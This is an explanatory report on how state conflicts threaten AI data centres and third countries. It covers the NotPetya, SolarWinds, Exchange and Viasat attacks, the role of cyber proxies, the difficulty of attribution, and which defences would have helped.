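# Cyber threats to AI infrastructure in state rivalry: proxies, shared software and defence

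## What AI infrastructure is and how a conflict between states can reach it

AI infrastructure is the data centres, chips, networks, software, data and stored models that companies and governments use to train and run AI systems. Private firms own most of it and sell access across borders, so a bank in one country may depend on a data centre in another. States in conflict have long attacked each other's computers, using their own intelligence services and hackers they hire or tolerate. These attacks have often harmed third countries, meaning states that are not party to the conflict. Now that states compete over AI, they also have a reason to attack the infrastructure it runs on.

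### Inside an AI data centre

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) is a good introduction to the layout of an AI data centre. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for American agencies and industry, released it as a draft for comment in July. The draft first divides the data centre into four zones according to what each part does, then lists threats and makes some basic recommendations.

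The computing zone holds the servers that train models and run finished ones to answer requests. These servers are packed with accelerators, chips such as graphics processors (GPUs) that carry out many calculations in parallel. High-speed links connect the accelerators within each rack and the racks to one another, so that tens of thousands of chips work as one computer. Connecting them this closely makes the system fragile. At this scale, some hardware fails every day, sometimes every hour, and Guo and Tomlinson warn that one failed server can halt a training run that has lasted weeks. Operators therefore save the half-trained model often so that they can restart from a recent copy, but each saved copy can also be stolen.

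The data storage zone holds the raw text, images and video used for training, and the trained models. The valuable part of a trained model is its weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone who copies them can run the model. The zone also takes in data from outside, fetches company documents or live database entries that a model consults while it answers, and sometimes passes models on to other organisations.

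All of that traffic, along with every user and administrator, comes through the access zone, which checks who they are. A program called an AI gateway receives requests and sends each to a suitable server, and the operator often logs the questions and answers. Scientific supercomputers also have an access zone, but Guo and Tomlinson rate the zone as more exposed in an AI service because it has more users of more kinds.

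Administrators use the management zone to set up machines, schedule jobs and watch for intruders. Each server has a small separate processor, the baseboard management controller, that lets them restart the machine, change its start-up settings and replace its lowest-level software without relying on the operating system. An intruder who takes over this zone may gain the same control.

Guo and Tomlinson's plan covers only the computing environment and leaves the site perimeter, the building, the control systems for power and cooling, the staff and the supply chain to a companion effort. In a conflict between states, some of these may be easier to attack than the computing environment. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, put the power draw of a rack of AI servers at 30 to 100 kilowatts, with some at 250. Above about 100 kilowatts, a rack needs liquid cooling, so an attacker can shut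 down the computers by stopping the pumps, without touching the software. Clancy and Naugle treat electricity, water, accelerators, datasets and skilled workers as points where a rival could apply pressure. Accelerator chips may have the fewest suppliers of these. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, points out that one company dominates the supply of chips for the most capable systems, another dominates their manufacture, and the factories need equipment from still others.

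### What an attacker may want

An attacker's most obvious aim is to steal weights or data. A stolen model saves the thief the cost of training, and the owner may not notice the theft because copying leaves the original in place. Lohn adds that a model gathers information that was previously held under separate permissions, so copying a model trained on a government's secret papers would be much like stealing the papers.

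An attacker may prefer to alter a model and leave it in service. They can plant material in the training data so that the model learns something they want, which is called data poisoning, or tamper with the stored weights. Cruder attacks interrupt service or training. Attackers can send requests that need so much computation that legitimate users get no answer, delay data that a training run needs, or attack the power and cooling.

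The remaining aim is to use the computing power. Guo and Tomlinson do not treat hijacked computing as a separate threat, and many operators may lose little more than the fee for the computing time. It looks more serious where governments restrict exports of advanced chips, because attackers may then be unable to buy the few weeks of accelerator time they steal.

The type of attack matters to the defender because successful sabotage is visible, while a thief, or someone running jobs on stolen computing time, needs the data centre to keep running normally. An operator who watches only for outages will miss both the theft and the unauthorised jobs.

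### Three routes into a third country

Suppose two states, Arvenia and Belmark, are at war, and a third, Corland, is at peace with both. The war can reach Corland's data centres in at least three ways.

One way a conflict can reach AI infrastructure is through a cyber proxy, a group or company outside the state's own services whose attacks the state orders, supports or tolerates. States control some proxies much more closely than others. For example, hackers whom the Arvenian police leave alone flood a Corland data centre with requests the week after Corland sends ammunition to Belmark.

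A conflict between states can also reach AI infrastructure through shared software. Data centres in rival and neutral countries run many of the same programs, including CUDA, which programmers use to run code on Nvidia's chips, and PyTorch, an open-source toolkit for building models. This allows supply-chain attacks, which reach their victims through a supplier, product or component they trust. For example, Arvenian intelligence might hide destructive code in an update to a job scheduler that Belmark's army uses, and a Corland university that installed the same update would lose its stored models.

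Corland may also be involved simply because the machines are there. For example, Belmark's tax office might rent servers in Corland, and Arvenian hackers might break into them through hijacked home routers in another Corland town. States keep what Lohn describes as deniable networks for distributing attacks, and the relay points in those networks have to be in some country. Hosting can also cause trouble for a neutral customer that keeps its data in a country at war. *The Impact of the Russia-Ukraine Conflict on the Cloud Computing Risk Landscape* (2025) warns that a hostile government might compel local suppliers, or the local staff of a global cloud company, to hand over data or access, which would expose clients abroad.

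Spillover is harm from a cyberattack to people or organisations outside the conflict it served, and it can be accidental or intended. The harm to the Corland university was accidental, since nobody in Arvenia had it in mind. The flooded data centre was targeted because of what its government did. The CyberPeace Institute's *Data & Methodology*, which explains how the institute records attacks linked to Russia's war on Ukraine, makes the same distinction. It lists disruption that follows a country's public stance or military aid separately from collateral damage that spreads from an attack on a Russian or Ukrainian organisation. Intended spillover can have a political motive. According to Conciliation Resources' *Bytes and bombs*, attacks on third countries in that war aim to wear down public support for governments that back Ukraine.

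A country can partly anticipate a deliberate attack because it knows when it has taken sides. It has no such warning of accidental harm, which even the attacker may not foresee. Lohn attributes this to the complexity of connected systems, in which an attack can fail, do more damage than the attacker wanted or hit someone else.

The two can look alike to the victim. In September 2020 ransomware, which locks up data until the victim pays, disabled 30 servers at the University Hospital in Düsseldorf, forcing it to cancel hundreds of operations. The ransom note was addressed to the city's Heinrich Heine University, which suggests that the attackers hit the hospital by mistake. *Cyber crossover and its escalatory risks for Europe* (2023), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), recounts that early reports blamed Russian sources, but the attackers turned out to be Ukrainian.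 That misattribution is relevant to wars too, although this attack was a crime with no war behind it.

### Why it is hard to say who did it

Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack and which state, if any, is responsible. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* calls it difficult but not impossible. Investigators examine the attackers' habits, their malicious software and the servers that controlled it, along with what governments and companies know about who would want to harm the victim. A single clue rarely settles much. If the trail ends at a router in Corland, investigators have found a relay point and must still find out who used it. *Rising From the Ashes*, a 2026 paper on AI agents in cybersecurity, notes that attackers also plant false flags and reuse other groups' tools. The paper says one well-supported attribution takes weeks of an analyst's time.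 Lohn says a case can take months or years to conclude, by which time public anger may have faded.

AI may make it both harder and easier to identify who is behind an attack. If Russian and Chinese hackers have the same model write their attack scripts, investigators can learn less from the scripts about who ordered them. But investigators can still consider motives, who owns the servers and what commanders wrote in their messages, and Lohn thinks AI could help them put such evidence together faster.

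*The Attribution Story of WhisperGate* (2025) examines the destructive malware that struck Ukrainian organisations in January 2022. The attackers posed as Polish hackers in messages they left on government websites. Analysts came to agree that Russian military intelligence, the GRU, was behind the attack, but kept disagreeing about which GRU group had carried it out. Microsoft replaced its provisional label for the attackers with a named GRU-linked group, Cadet Blizzard, only in April 2023. Knowing that the GRU was responsible is probably enough for a government deciding whether to impose sanctions, but a defender needs to know which group it was to anticipate its methods. Identifying the group is harder because each security company has its own attribution methods and its own catalogue of names for state-backed groups. *Hesperus is Phosphorus* (2025) blames the resulting confusion for slower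 and poorer responses to attacks.

The CyberPeace Institute distinguishes four kinds of attribution: technical, based on forensic traces; political, in which a state names a culprit on its own judgement; legal, made by a court or through sanctions; and self-attribution, in which a group claims an attack. When a proxy is involved, technical attribution can correctly identify the group without establishing whether a state ordered the attack or merely tolerated it.

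### Whose attacks get counted

Most public figures on cyberattacks come from security companies, which mainly see attacks on their own customers. For *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2020) collected 629 public reports by such companies from 2009 to 2018, and 71 by independent research centres. They argue that the companies' free reports serve largely as advertising for paid services, and so favour wealthy victims, ingenious methods and attackers whom customers already fear. Only 82 of the 629 company reports (13%) discussed an attack on civil society groups. The companies attributed 40 such campaigns to states, 35 of them to China, Russia or Iran, while the independent centres documented more operations by other governments than by those three. Maschmeyer and colleagues concede that the three may be the main culprits and that the independent centres are biased towards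 civil society. Even so, the centres found operations that the companies had missed.

*The rise of responsible behavior*, by Yoffe, Matania and Sommer, describes Western companies balancing business against national security when they report on hackers working for Western states. The absence of a public report is therefore weak evidence that nothing happened. An attack on a leading AI company is probably more likely to be reported than one on a small computing centre in a neutral country, because the leading company can pay for investigators and makes a more impressive case study.

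Pooling data from many sources helps up to a point. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) draws on almost a hundred contributors, including police forces and insurers, and covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. It reports that 48% of them involved a third party, meaning a supplier or other outside firm. An appendix to the full edition, Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), explains that such a percentage describes successful break-ins that somebody noticed and reported. It does not give an organisation's chance of suffering one, and classified breaches are less likely to be in the data.

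Counts of attacks in a particular war mostly have these limits too, because their compilers rely on other people's reports. CERT-EU, which handles cybersecurity for the EU's institutions, recorded 806 attacks connected with the war in Ukraine from over 142 sources, and had little first-hand knowledge of the attacks inside Ukraine. The CyberPeace Institute counted 3,225 attacks and incidents between January 2022 and December 2023, but its total also depends on its counting rules. When one campaign hits several sectors, the institute records one entry for each sector rather than each victim, so a wave of attacks on forty banks can count once, and a wave on a bank, a ministry and a railway can count three times.

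### Several attackers at once

Uncertainty about the attacker matters partly because no single defence works against everybody. AI infrastructure faces a multi-source threat, meaning that states, proxies, criminals, suppliers and insiders can all endanger it at the same time. Lohn sorts attackers into states, criminals, terrorists, politically motivated hackers, thrill seekers and insiders, but adds that the categories overlap. A state may recruit an insider, and some criminal gangs include government hackers earning extra money.

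A criminal who wants money can rob another company instead, so being harder to attack than other companies is a reasonable defence. It does little against a state that wants one particular model, since Lohn reports that defenders generally assume a good enough team will get into any system given time. Defenders can also mistake one kind of attacker for another. SIPRI describes operations in which apparent ransomware was a decoy for a wiper, a program that permanently destroys data. A company prepared for extortion might spend the first hours deciding whether to pay, even though payment could not recover the data.

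The same mismatch appears in the technology. Firewalls are designed to keep out external attackers, and Guo and Tomlinson judge them often inadequate against insiders, stolen passwords and attacks through suppliers. Confidential computing uses hardware to keep data and models unreadable to the machine's operator while they are in use. It protects better against a technician who wants to copy the weights, but it doesn't stop the same technician from shutting off the cooling.

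## 2010–2021: Attacks spread through shared software

In the summer of 2010, security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a worm (a program that copies itself between computers). It searched for a particular kind of industrial controller and changed its instructions while hiding the change from the operators. In *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*, the New York Times journalist David Sanger later traced the worm to a secret American campaign against Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Israel helped develop the code, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn's summary of the Times report, which was based on 18 months of interviews with officials. Neither government has acknowledged the operation.

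The worm spread far beyond Natanz. The *Stuxnet Dossier*, by the American security company Symantec, counted about 100,000 infected computers by the end of September 2010. About 60% of them were in Iran, but the company saw traffic from more than 155 countries. The real total was probably higher, because Symantec could count only computers that contacted the attackers' servers.

Sanger blames a programming error for letting Stuxnet out of Natanz and onto the internet. Symantec's analysts, however, traced 12,000 infections back to five organisations with a presence in Iran. Because the worm spread only over local networks and on USB sticks, they concluded that it had left through those organisations' partners. Symantec has the better evidence about the route, because every copy of Stuxnet kept a record of the computers it had passed through.

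Stuxnet did little harm to most of the computers it infected abroad, because it sabotaged only equipment that matched its target. Its developers had also put some limits on its spread: a copy on a USB stick deleted itself after three infections. NotPetya, released seven years later, had no comparable test of whose computer it was destroying.

### NotPetya, June 2017

Russia had annexed Crimea in 2014, and Russian and Ukrainian forces were still fighting in 2017. The NotPetya attack began at Intellect Service, the Ukrainian company behind M.E.Doc, a program businesses used to file their taxes. *NotPetya*, a Columbia University case study (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021), reports that about a million businesses used the program, or 80% of those in Ukraine. The attackers reportedly stole an employee's password and got into a server that nobody had updated for four years. They then hid a backdoor,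 a concealed means of access, in M.E.Doc's updates.

*Analysis of TeleBots' cunning backdoor* (2017), published on the security company ESET's blog WeLiveSecurity, reported that at least three M.E.Doc updates contained the backdoor, on 14 April, 15 May and 22 June. The backdoor was inside a module that otherwise worked normally, and ESET thought it very unlikely that the attackers could have put it there without M.E.Doc's source code. Some customers had therefore been exposed for ten weeks by the morning of 27 June, when M.E.Doc's updater launched the destructive program.

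From there NotPetya spread automatically. Microsoft's *New ransomware, old techniques* (2017) describes two methods, which were much more damaging together than either would have been alone:

- It exploited flaws in the way Windows shares files, using leaked tools. One was EternalBlue, which the US National Security Agency had developed and kept secret for five years. Microsoft had fixed the flaws on 14 March, so this worked only on computers without the update.
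- It collected passwords from the infected computer and used them, with Windows' own administration tools, to run itself on other machines. This worked on fully updated computers too.

If an administrator had logged in to one neglected computer, NotPetya could therefore use it to take down an otherwise well-maintained network. On each machine, it encrypted the files, damaged the part of the disk that the computer needs to start, and forced a restart within about an hour. It then displayed a ransom demand, but paying was useless because the attackers had kept no means of decrypting the data. NotPetya was in effect a wiper.

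The shipping company Maersk had installed M.E.Doc on a computer in Odessa. Within minutes, computers were failing at its offices and ports around the world, and staff needed about two hours to disconnect the global network. Seventeen of Maersk's 76 ports stopped operating. The company's IT managers had already warned of outdated systems and too few barriers inside the network. According to Steinberg and colleagues, Maersk had budgeted for a redesign, but it never went ahead because it did not count towards the executives' pay.

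Maersk had backups of most individual servers but none of its domain controllers, the roughly 150 servers that map the network and control who can use what. Each domain controller held a copy of the same data and could restore the others if they failed one at a time, but NotPetya destroyed all but one of them together. The surviving one, in Ghana, was offline because of a power cut. The office's connection was too slow to send the data, so an employee carried it to Nigeria, and a colleague flew it from there to Britain. Maersk rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, though full recovery took nearly two months.

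Some victims had fewer ways to work around the damage. Heritage Valley, a Pennsylvania health system with two hospitals, could not use its surgery, radiology and cardiology computers for about a week. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) puts the combined losses of Heritage Valley, a FedEx subsidiary and an American drug company at nearly $1 billion. The six officers, from Russian military intelligence, are presumed innocent unless convicted.

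### Why it left Ukraine

Microsoft saw the first infections in Ukraine, on more than 12,500 machines, and then others in 64 more countries. MS-ISAC's *Cyber Alert* (2017), from an American centre that warns state and local governments of cyberattacks, attributed the wide outbreak to large companies with extensive internal and business-to-business networks. The worm does not seem to have crossed the open internet. A foreign company with a branch in Ukraine needed software for Ukrainian taxes. If it had also connected the branch's network to its own, the worm could spread to its sites abroad, for example from Odessa to a port in New Jersey.

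Sources disagree on whether the attackers meant to harm foreign companies. Steinberg and colleagues think Russia meant to punish them for doing business in Ukraine, while the economists who later studied the losses call the spread inadvertent. The choice of M.E.Doc fits both views, because it gave the attackers access to companies operating in Ukraine regardless of who owned them. But NotPetya also infected the Russian state companies Rosneft and Gazprom, which surely nobody in Moscow wanted. Most plausibly, the attackers expected to hurt foreign companies' Ukrainian offices and gave little thought to how far the damage would spread beyond them. For a third country, such carelessness may be more dangerous than deliberate targeting, because good relations with the attacker offer no protection against it.

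Damage at home might make attackers more careful. The Irregular Warfare Initiative argues that fear of economic spillover makes states somewhat wary of offensive cyber operations, but it adds that unintended effects have mostly been limited so far and that NotPetya is a single case.

### What the victims' customers lost

Companies that never had the worm on their computers also lost money, because their suppliers had stopped working. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), three economists in the US Federal Reserve system, measured these losses in *Pirates without Borders*, published by the New York Fed.

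The researchers first searched American company filings and more than 4,500 newspaper articles for direct victims. They excluded Ukrainian and Russian firms and any firm not listed on a stock exchange, which left eight. They then used a database of almost a million trading relationships to identify 233 customers and 320 suppliers of those eight. Their profit data came from the yearly accounts of 15,781 companies from 2014 to 2018.

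Profits change for many reasons, so the study compares each affected customer with companies of similar size in the same industry and country that did not buy from the eight. The study's example is a pair of American medical equipment makers, one that ships with Maersk and one with Evergreen Marine. Suppose that after the attack the first maker's yearly profit falls from 6% of its assets to 4%, and the second's from 6% to 5.3%. The second maker's fall of 0.7 points is an estimate of how much the first's profit would have fallen without the attack, and the remaining 1.3 points are the estimated effect of the attack. This comparison is reasonable because the two groups' profits had moved together before 2017, and because a customer's own security did not affect whether NotPetya stopped its shipping company.

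The average effect across the real customers was also 1.3 percentage points, about a quarter of the 5% that a typical company in the sample earned on its assets.

Merck reported losses of $670 million (Steinberg and colleagues give $870 million), FedEx $400 million, Maersk $300 million and Mondelez $180 million. The other four direct victims lost $267 million between them, bringing the total to about $1.8 billion. Crosignani and colleagues estimate that the victims' customers lost $7.3 billion, or about four dollars for every dollar the victims lost. The first version of the study put customers' losses at $15 billion, the figure reported in Roland's *Biggest cyberattack ever caused $15 billion loss to customers* (2020). The version in the Journal of Financial Economics, *Pirates without borders* (2023), keeps the four-fold ratio.

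That ratio deserves less confidence than the 1.3 points. It is fairly safe to say that the customers suffered, but the dollar loss is much less certain. The averages in the 2021 revision imply that the affected customers held roughly $9 trillion in assets and made about $560 billion a year in operating profit. The published loss of $7.3 billion is 1.3% of that profit. This seems to be a mistake, because the measured fall was 1.3 points of profit relative to assets, and 1.3% of the assets is nearly $120 billion. That larger sum is hard to believe, since a White House assessment put all of NotPetya's damage at $10 billion. The average may produce such a large sum because it gives small and large companies equal weight, so applying it to total assets scales up the losses of smaller customers to the size of the largest ones.

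The losses fell on customers with few alternatives. Profitability dropped by 2.9 points among those with one to four suppliers in the affected supplier's industry, with no measurable drop among those with five or more. Customers also did worse when the supplier's product was specialised and hard to replace. The comparison doesn't entirely rule out that companies with more suppliers may simply be better run, but the pattern is consistent with the ability to buy elsewhere having helped. This matters for anyone who rents all their AI computing from one provider.

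The study found no significant effect on the direct customers' own customers or on the direct victims' suppliers. The affected companies drew on bank credit and did not cut jobs or investment. *Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions* (2021), a summary on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, points out that NotPetya had left the banks working and that the outcome might otherwise have been much worse. Within six months the affected customers were taking on more new suppliers than similar companies, and in the following year they were more likely to drop the supplier hit by the attack.

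### SolarWinds and Exchange Server

The next big attack through an altered update was a spying operation, and the attackers were far more selective. SolarWinds, an American company, sells a program called Orion that administrators use to monitor their networks. The attackers broke into the company and planted a tool on the machine that builds Orion from its source code. During each build, the tool swapped in an altered file, then put the original back. SolarWinds signed the result as genuine and sent it to customers from March 2020. The United States later blamed the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service.

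The attack affected some 18,000 organisations, according to *Cyber risk management strategies and integration*, but most of them only received the backdoor. It lay dormant for up to two weeks, then reported to the attackers, who decided whether the victim was worth pursuing. In February 2021 the White House said the attackers had gone on to compromise nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The attackers reached some of these by other routes, so at most about one in 165 recipients was compromised this way, but the rest still had to check their systems.

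The Exchange Server attacks exploited mistakes in Microsoft's email software, which many organisations run on their own servers. Nobody had tampered with the software itself. On 2 March 2021 Microsoft released fixes for four flaws that together let an attacker take control of a server over the internet, and said that a Chinese state-sponsored group it called Hafnium was already exploiting the flaws. The early attacks, in January, had been fairly narrow, but around the time of the fixes other groups began breaking into any vulnerable server they could find. ESET soon counted at least ten groups and found intruders' remote-control scripts on more than 5,000 servers in over 115 countries. The British government later said that more than a quarter of a million servers had been affected.

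Microsoft counted nearly 400,000 unpatched servers on 1 March and about 82,000 on 12 March, a relatively quick drop. But the patch did not remove intruders who had already broken in. In April the FBI got court permission to delete the intruders' scripts from hundreds of American servers whose owners had not removed them.

The SolarWinds attackers had a reason to leave most of their victims alone, because every additional intrusion made discovery more likely. Once the Exchange flaws were public, no single group could limit their use, and criminals began exploiting flaws that had first been used for spying. Some of them installed ransomware. For defenders, installing updates at once was the right response to the Exchange flaws, but customers who promptly installed the compromised Orion or M.E.Doc updates installed a backdoor with them.

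### The case against uniform software

In 2003 Dan Geer and six other security specialists argued that the dominance of Microsoft's products was itself a danger, because every copy shares the same flaws. Suppose 100 data centres all run different software, and each has a 5% chance of a serious breach in any year. About five will be breached in a typical year, and more than 15 would be very unlikely. Now suppose all 100 run the same software, and whatever breaches one breaches the rest. The long-run average is still five breaches a year, but now all 100 centres are breached together in about one year in 20, and none are in the other years. When all of them are breached, no neighbouring centre has spare capacity, and everyone is trying to hire the same repair specialists.

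Engineers call this common-cause failure, which is when supposedly separate systems fail at the same time because they share something. For example, Maersk had about 150 domain controllers in many countries, but together they gave little more protection against NotPetya than a single one would have.

There are also good arguments for shared software. When everyone runs the same product, one company can fix it for everyone, as Microsoft did with the Windows flaws 15 weeks before NotPetya exploited them. Less common software may also be less well maintained. M.E.Doc was a local product from a company whose server was four years out of date, and relying on many such suppliers would give attackers more outdated servers to target. A company that runs five different systems to avoid depending on one also has to keep up with the flaws in all five.

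The New York Fed study doesn't settle this. It shows an advantage in having several suppliers, but most of them presumably ran Windows too, and they were useful because NotPetya had no path into their networks. Separating networks may therefore provide much of the protection that people hope to get from varied software, at least against a worm that needs a connection. It would have helped less against the Exchange flaws, which attackers could exploit over the internet in thousands of unconnected organisations at once. Data centres that depend on CUDA or PyTorch face both kinds of exposure.

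### Which defences would have helped

*Cyberattacks in supply chains* (Zhang, Ba and Li, 2026) examines seven well-known incidents and describes supply-chain attacks as exploiting trust in third parties to get past defences at the edge of the network. NotPetya therefore drew attention to two older precautions: network segmentation, which divides a network into parts and restricts traffic between them, and offline backups, which cannot be reached over a network.

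After the SolarWinds and Exchange attacks, a US executive order of May 2021 pushed federal agencies towards zero trust, a design that checks every request, wherever in the network it comes from. The order also asked for better protection of the systems suppliers use to build software, and for a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components. In a signed build, the supplier attaches a digital signature, which customers can use to confirm that the file came from the holder of the supplier's key and has not changed since it was signed.

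| Defence | NotPetya | SolarWinds | Exchange Server |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network segmentation | Admits the update, but can confine the worm to the Ukrainian branch | Admits the update, but can cut the backdoor off from the attackers | Limits movement beyond the mail server |
| Offline backups | Stop no step, but shorten the recovery | No help against spying | Help only against later ransomware |
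| Zero trust | Hinders spread by stolen passwords | Limits what intruders can reach, unless they forge logins | Stops strangers if the check comes before the server |
| Signed builds | Stop the update only if the attackers lack the signing key and cannot alter the source | Fail, because SolarWinds signed the altered version | No help |
| Software bill of materials | Stops no step | Stops no step; may help to find affected copies | Stops no step |

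The case for segmentation is the strongest. Steinberg and colleagues conclude that it would have contained the damage at Maersk. Crosignani and colleagues note that the advertising group WPP lost only about $15 million because its systems were not fully integrated, although the comparison with Maersk is loose because WPP has no ports to run. For SolarWinds, the useful barrier was between Orion and the internet. The American cybersecurity agency CISA told a senator in 2021 that a firewall blocking all outgoing connections from the Orion server would have neutralised the backdoor, though it doubted that every organisation could work that way. AI data centres face a similar difficulty because their accelerators are closely linked, so it is probably easier to isolate the management zone than to divide up the computing zone.

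An accidental offline backup in Ghana saved Maersk. Copies that constantly update one another protect against broken hardware but do very little against an attacker. An offline copy of the weights would let an AI company survive a wiper, though the company would have one more copy to guard. The age of a backup also matters, since a full backup of an Orion server from the summer of 2020 could restore the backdoor.

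Zero trust is harder to judge because it is a way of designing networks, and products vary in how fully they implement it. It would have helped against NotPetya's use of stolen passwords if administrators' accounts had required a second proof of identity and had worked on fewer machines. It would have helped less against EternalBlue, which attacked Windows file sharing directly and needed no password. The remedy for that was to install the March update or block the connection. In some of the SolarWinds intrusions, the attackers forged the tokens that a login system issues to approved users. A network that checks every request against that login system will accept the forged tokens. Relying so heavily on the identity system also makes it a very attractive target.

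Code signing had already failed as a protection in 2010, when Stuxnet's drivers carried valid signatures made with a certificate belonging to Realtek, a chip company. The issuer revoked that certificate on 16 July, and the next day ESET identified another Stuxnet driver, signed with a certificate from a second company, JMicron. The SolarWinds attackers didn't need to steal a key, because the company itself signed the software containing their code. A better protection, which SolarWinds adopted afterwards, is to build the same source code on several separate machines and compare the results. This exposes a machine that alters the code during the build, but it would miss a change in the source code itself, a concern raised by ESET's findings about M.E.Doc.

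A bill of materials would not have stopped any of these attacks. M.E.Doc's backdoor was in a legitimate module, and organisations that ran Exchange already knew they had it. Such lists help organisations find out which of their products contain a flawed component. Many needed to do this in December 2021, when researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component that a great many programs use to record their activity. Many organisations did not know which of their products contained it and spent weeks finding out. An accurate list would have shortened the search, but it would not have shown whether an intruder had already used the flaw.

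## 2022–2024: Proxies and spillover in Russia's war on Ukraine

On 24 February 2022, the morning Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, tens of thousands of modems across Europe went offline. They connected to KA-SAT, a satellite broadband network owned by the American company Viasat.

According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), the attackers got in through a misconfigured VPN appliance, a device that lets staff connect from outside, and entered the trusted network that technicians use to manage the system. From there they reached the part that controls customers' modems and sent legitimate management commands to many of them at once. The commands overwrote key data in the modems' memory, so the modems could no longer connect. Viasat found no evidence that the attackers had touched the satellite or tampered with the modems' software updates.

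The outage cut off service to several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. Reuters reported that it also disabled remote monitoring of thousands of wind turbines made by the German manufacturer Enercon, though the turbines kept turning. A factory reset would restore a modem, but sending a new one was often quicker, and Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacements in the first five weeks.

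The damage spread beyond Ukraine because of how the network was divided. All the disabled modems were in one consumer partition, which a subsidiary of the satellite company Eutelsat ran on Viasat's behalf. The partition served Ukraine and much of the rest of Europe with no barrier between them, so anyone who could command the Ukrainian modems could command the others too. The attack did not disrupt service for Viasat's mobile and government customers, which the company managed separately.

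The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Viasat's satellite broadband service* (2022), an entry in the American think tank's list of state-backed cyberattacks, names the GRU as the attacker and reports that Ukraine lost military communications at the start of the war. Ukrainian forces had presumably been using the ordinary commercial service, since the government customers that Viasat managed directly were unaffected. Most of the disabled modems were outside Ukraine, and it is unclear whether the attackers intended this or only accepted it.

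### Moscow's proxies

The GRU apparently carried out the Viasat attack itself, but outsiders took part in many of the operations that followed. *Holding state-sponsored hackers and other cyber proxies to account* (Hakmeh, Moynihan and Prakash, 2026), a study for the London policy institute Chatham House, sorts these outsiders by their relationship with the Russian state. It focuses on 2022 to 2024.

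The proxies closest to the state are people whom an intelligence service commissions for a task but gives some choice of timing, methods and tools. An American indictment describes Amin Stigal, a Russian civilian, in roughly this role. Prosecutors say he set up online infrastructure that GRU officers used in attacks, including the WhisperGate malware attack of January 2022. The GRU gains extra help and infrastructure that doesn't lead investigators straight to a military unit. It keeps most of the control over the attack, but has to trust an outsider with its secrets.

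Russian authorities also leave some criminal gangs alone as long as they avoid victims in Russia and allied countries. One of these gangs, LockBit, rented its ransomware to affiliates, who broke into organisations and shared the ransom with the gang. Moscow gets disruption in rival countries without paying for it. But the affiliates want money, so the state has little say in whom they attack or when.

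Hacktivists, who attack for a political cause, mostly get encouragement and publicity from the state. The pro-Russian group NoName057(16) floods websites with traffic until they stop responding, often just after a government has announced sanctions or military aid. American prosecutors attribute more than 1,500 attacks to it between March 2022 and June 2025, on targets including government agencies, banks, railways and ports. The attacks give the Kremlin a quick, public reprisal for these decisions, but it has to accept that the volunteers largely direct themselves. Another group, KillNet, called for attacks on hospital websites, although the law of war protects hospitals. In 2023 KillNet told the BBC that it would follow the Red Cross's new rules for civilian hackers, but other groups did not agree to them.

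Private companies supply the rest with services such as custom tools, anonymous connections and "bulletproof" hosting. Bulletproof hosts rent out servers and ignore complaints about what customers do with them. The United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a hosting company from the Russian city of Barnaul, in February 2025 for supplying LockBit's affiliates, and Dutch police then seized 127 of its servers in Amsterdam. The state gains infrastructure that it doesn't have to build or own, but such a company will serve almost anyone who pays and may keep its machines where foreign police can reach them, as Zservers did.

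Hakmeh and colleagues stress that these categories overlap and that groups rename themselves, split up and change roles. Other states have their own arrangements. China, for example, uses contractors, and North Korea uses third countries.

### Deniability and control

The usual explanation for using proxies is that a state can deny what they did. It can do so even when no one really doubts its involvement. *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026) gives the example of the "little green men", the soldiers without insignia who appeared in Ukraine in 2014. There was little doubt where they came from, but Moscow could still deny having sent them. A victim with reasons to avoid a confrontation may find such a denial convenient.

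Scholars disagree about the value of deniability. Cormac and Aldrich (2018) argue that plausible deniability barely existed even in its supposed heyday and has little place in this century. Leslie, in the Journal of Intelligence, Conflict, and Warfare, argues that states create ambiguity deliberately, and that outsourcing lets them shed risk while keeping the strategic benefit and plausible deniability. *Honing Cyber Attribution* suggests a practical reason the ambiguity lasts, since few public clues connect a sponsor to an attack, especially when intermediaries carry it out. These positions are partly compatible, because a denial that no intelligence service believes may still be useful if it makes the victim's government hesitate or the public blame the sponsor less.

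There is some evidence that the public blames a sponsoring state less when a proxy carries out the attack. *Do Proxies Provide Plausible Deniability?* describes experiments in three surveys, in which Americans responded this way to hypothetical attacks by Chinese, Russian and Iranian actors. However, Sukin and Hedgecock point out that respondents were no less supportive of forceful retaliation against the proxy than against its sponsor.

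Sukin and Hedgecock ran an experiment with 735 cadets at the US Military Academy. Each cadet read one of six versions of an attack in Somalia whose casualties were four American soldiers and eight Somali civilians, then chose a response. The attack was either armed or cyber, and the attacker was the Iranian army, an insurgent group sponsored by Iran, or an insurgent group with no named sponsor. The cadets were more likely to escalate after a deniable attack, but the responses they chose were less intense.

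The finding on escalation deserves some caution because of how the researchers scored responses. They counted a response as escalation if it answered a cyberattack with armed force, or struck the sponsor instead of the proxy. Cadets who read about a cyberattack by insurgents could escalate in both ways, but those who read about an armed attack by the Iranian army could not escalate at all, because that attack was already at the top of both scales. At least some of the difference comes from this scoring. The cadets' guesses about who was responsible may be more informative. Of the 245 who read about insurgents with no named sponsor, 104 thought no state was behind them, 44 suspected Iran, 29 China and 20 Russia. A deniable attack can evidently bring suspicion on an uninvolved state.

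A state with a history of using proxies may also struggle to be believed when its denials are true. In autumn 2026 somebody attacked refrigeration units in European supermarkets and spoiled millions of euros' worth of frozen food. The Moscow Times' *Moscow Denies It's Behind Freezer Attacks at European Supermarkets* (2026) reports that the Kremlin dismissed growing speculation about a Russian role. Nobody had publicly established who was responsible at that point, and the denial did little to settle the question.

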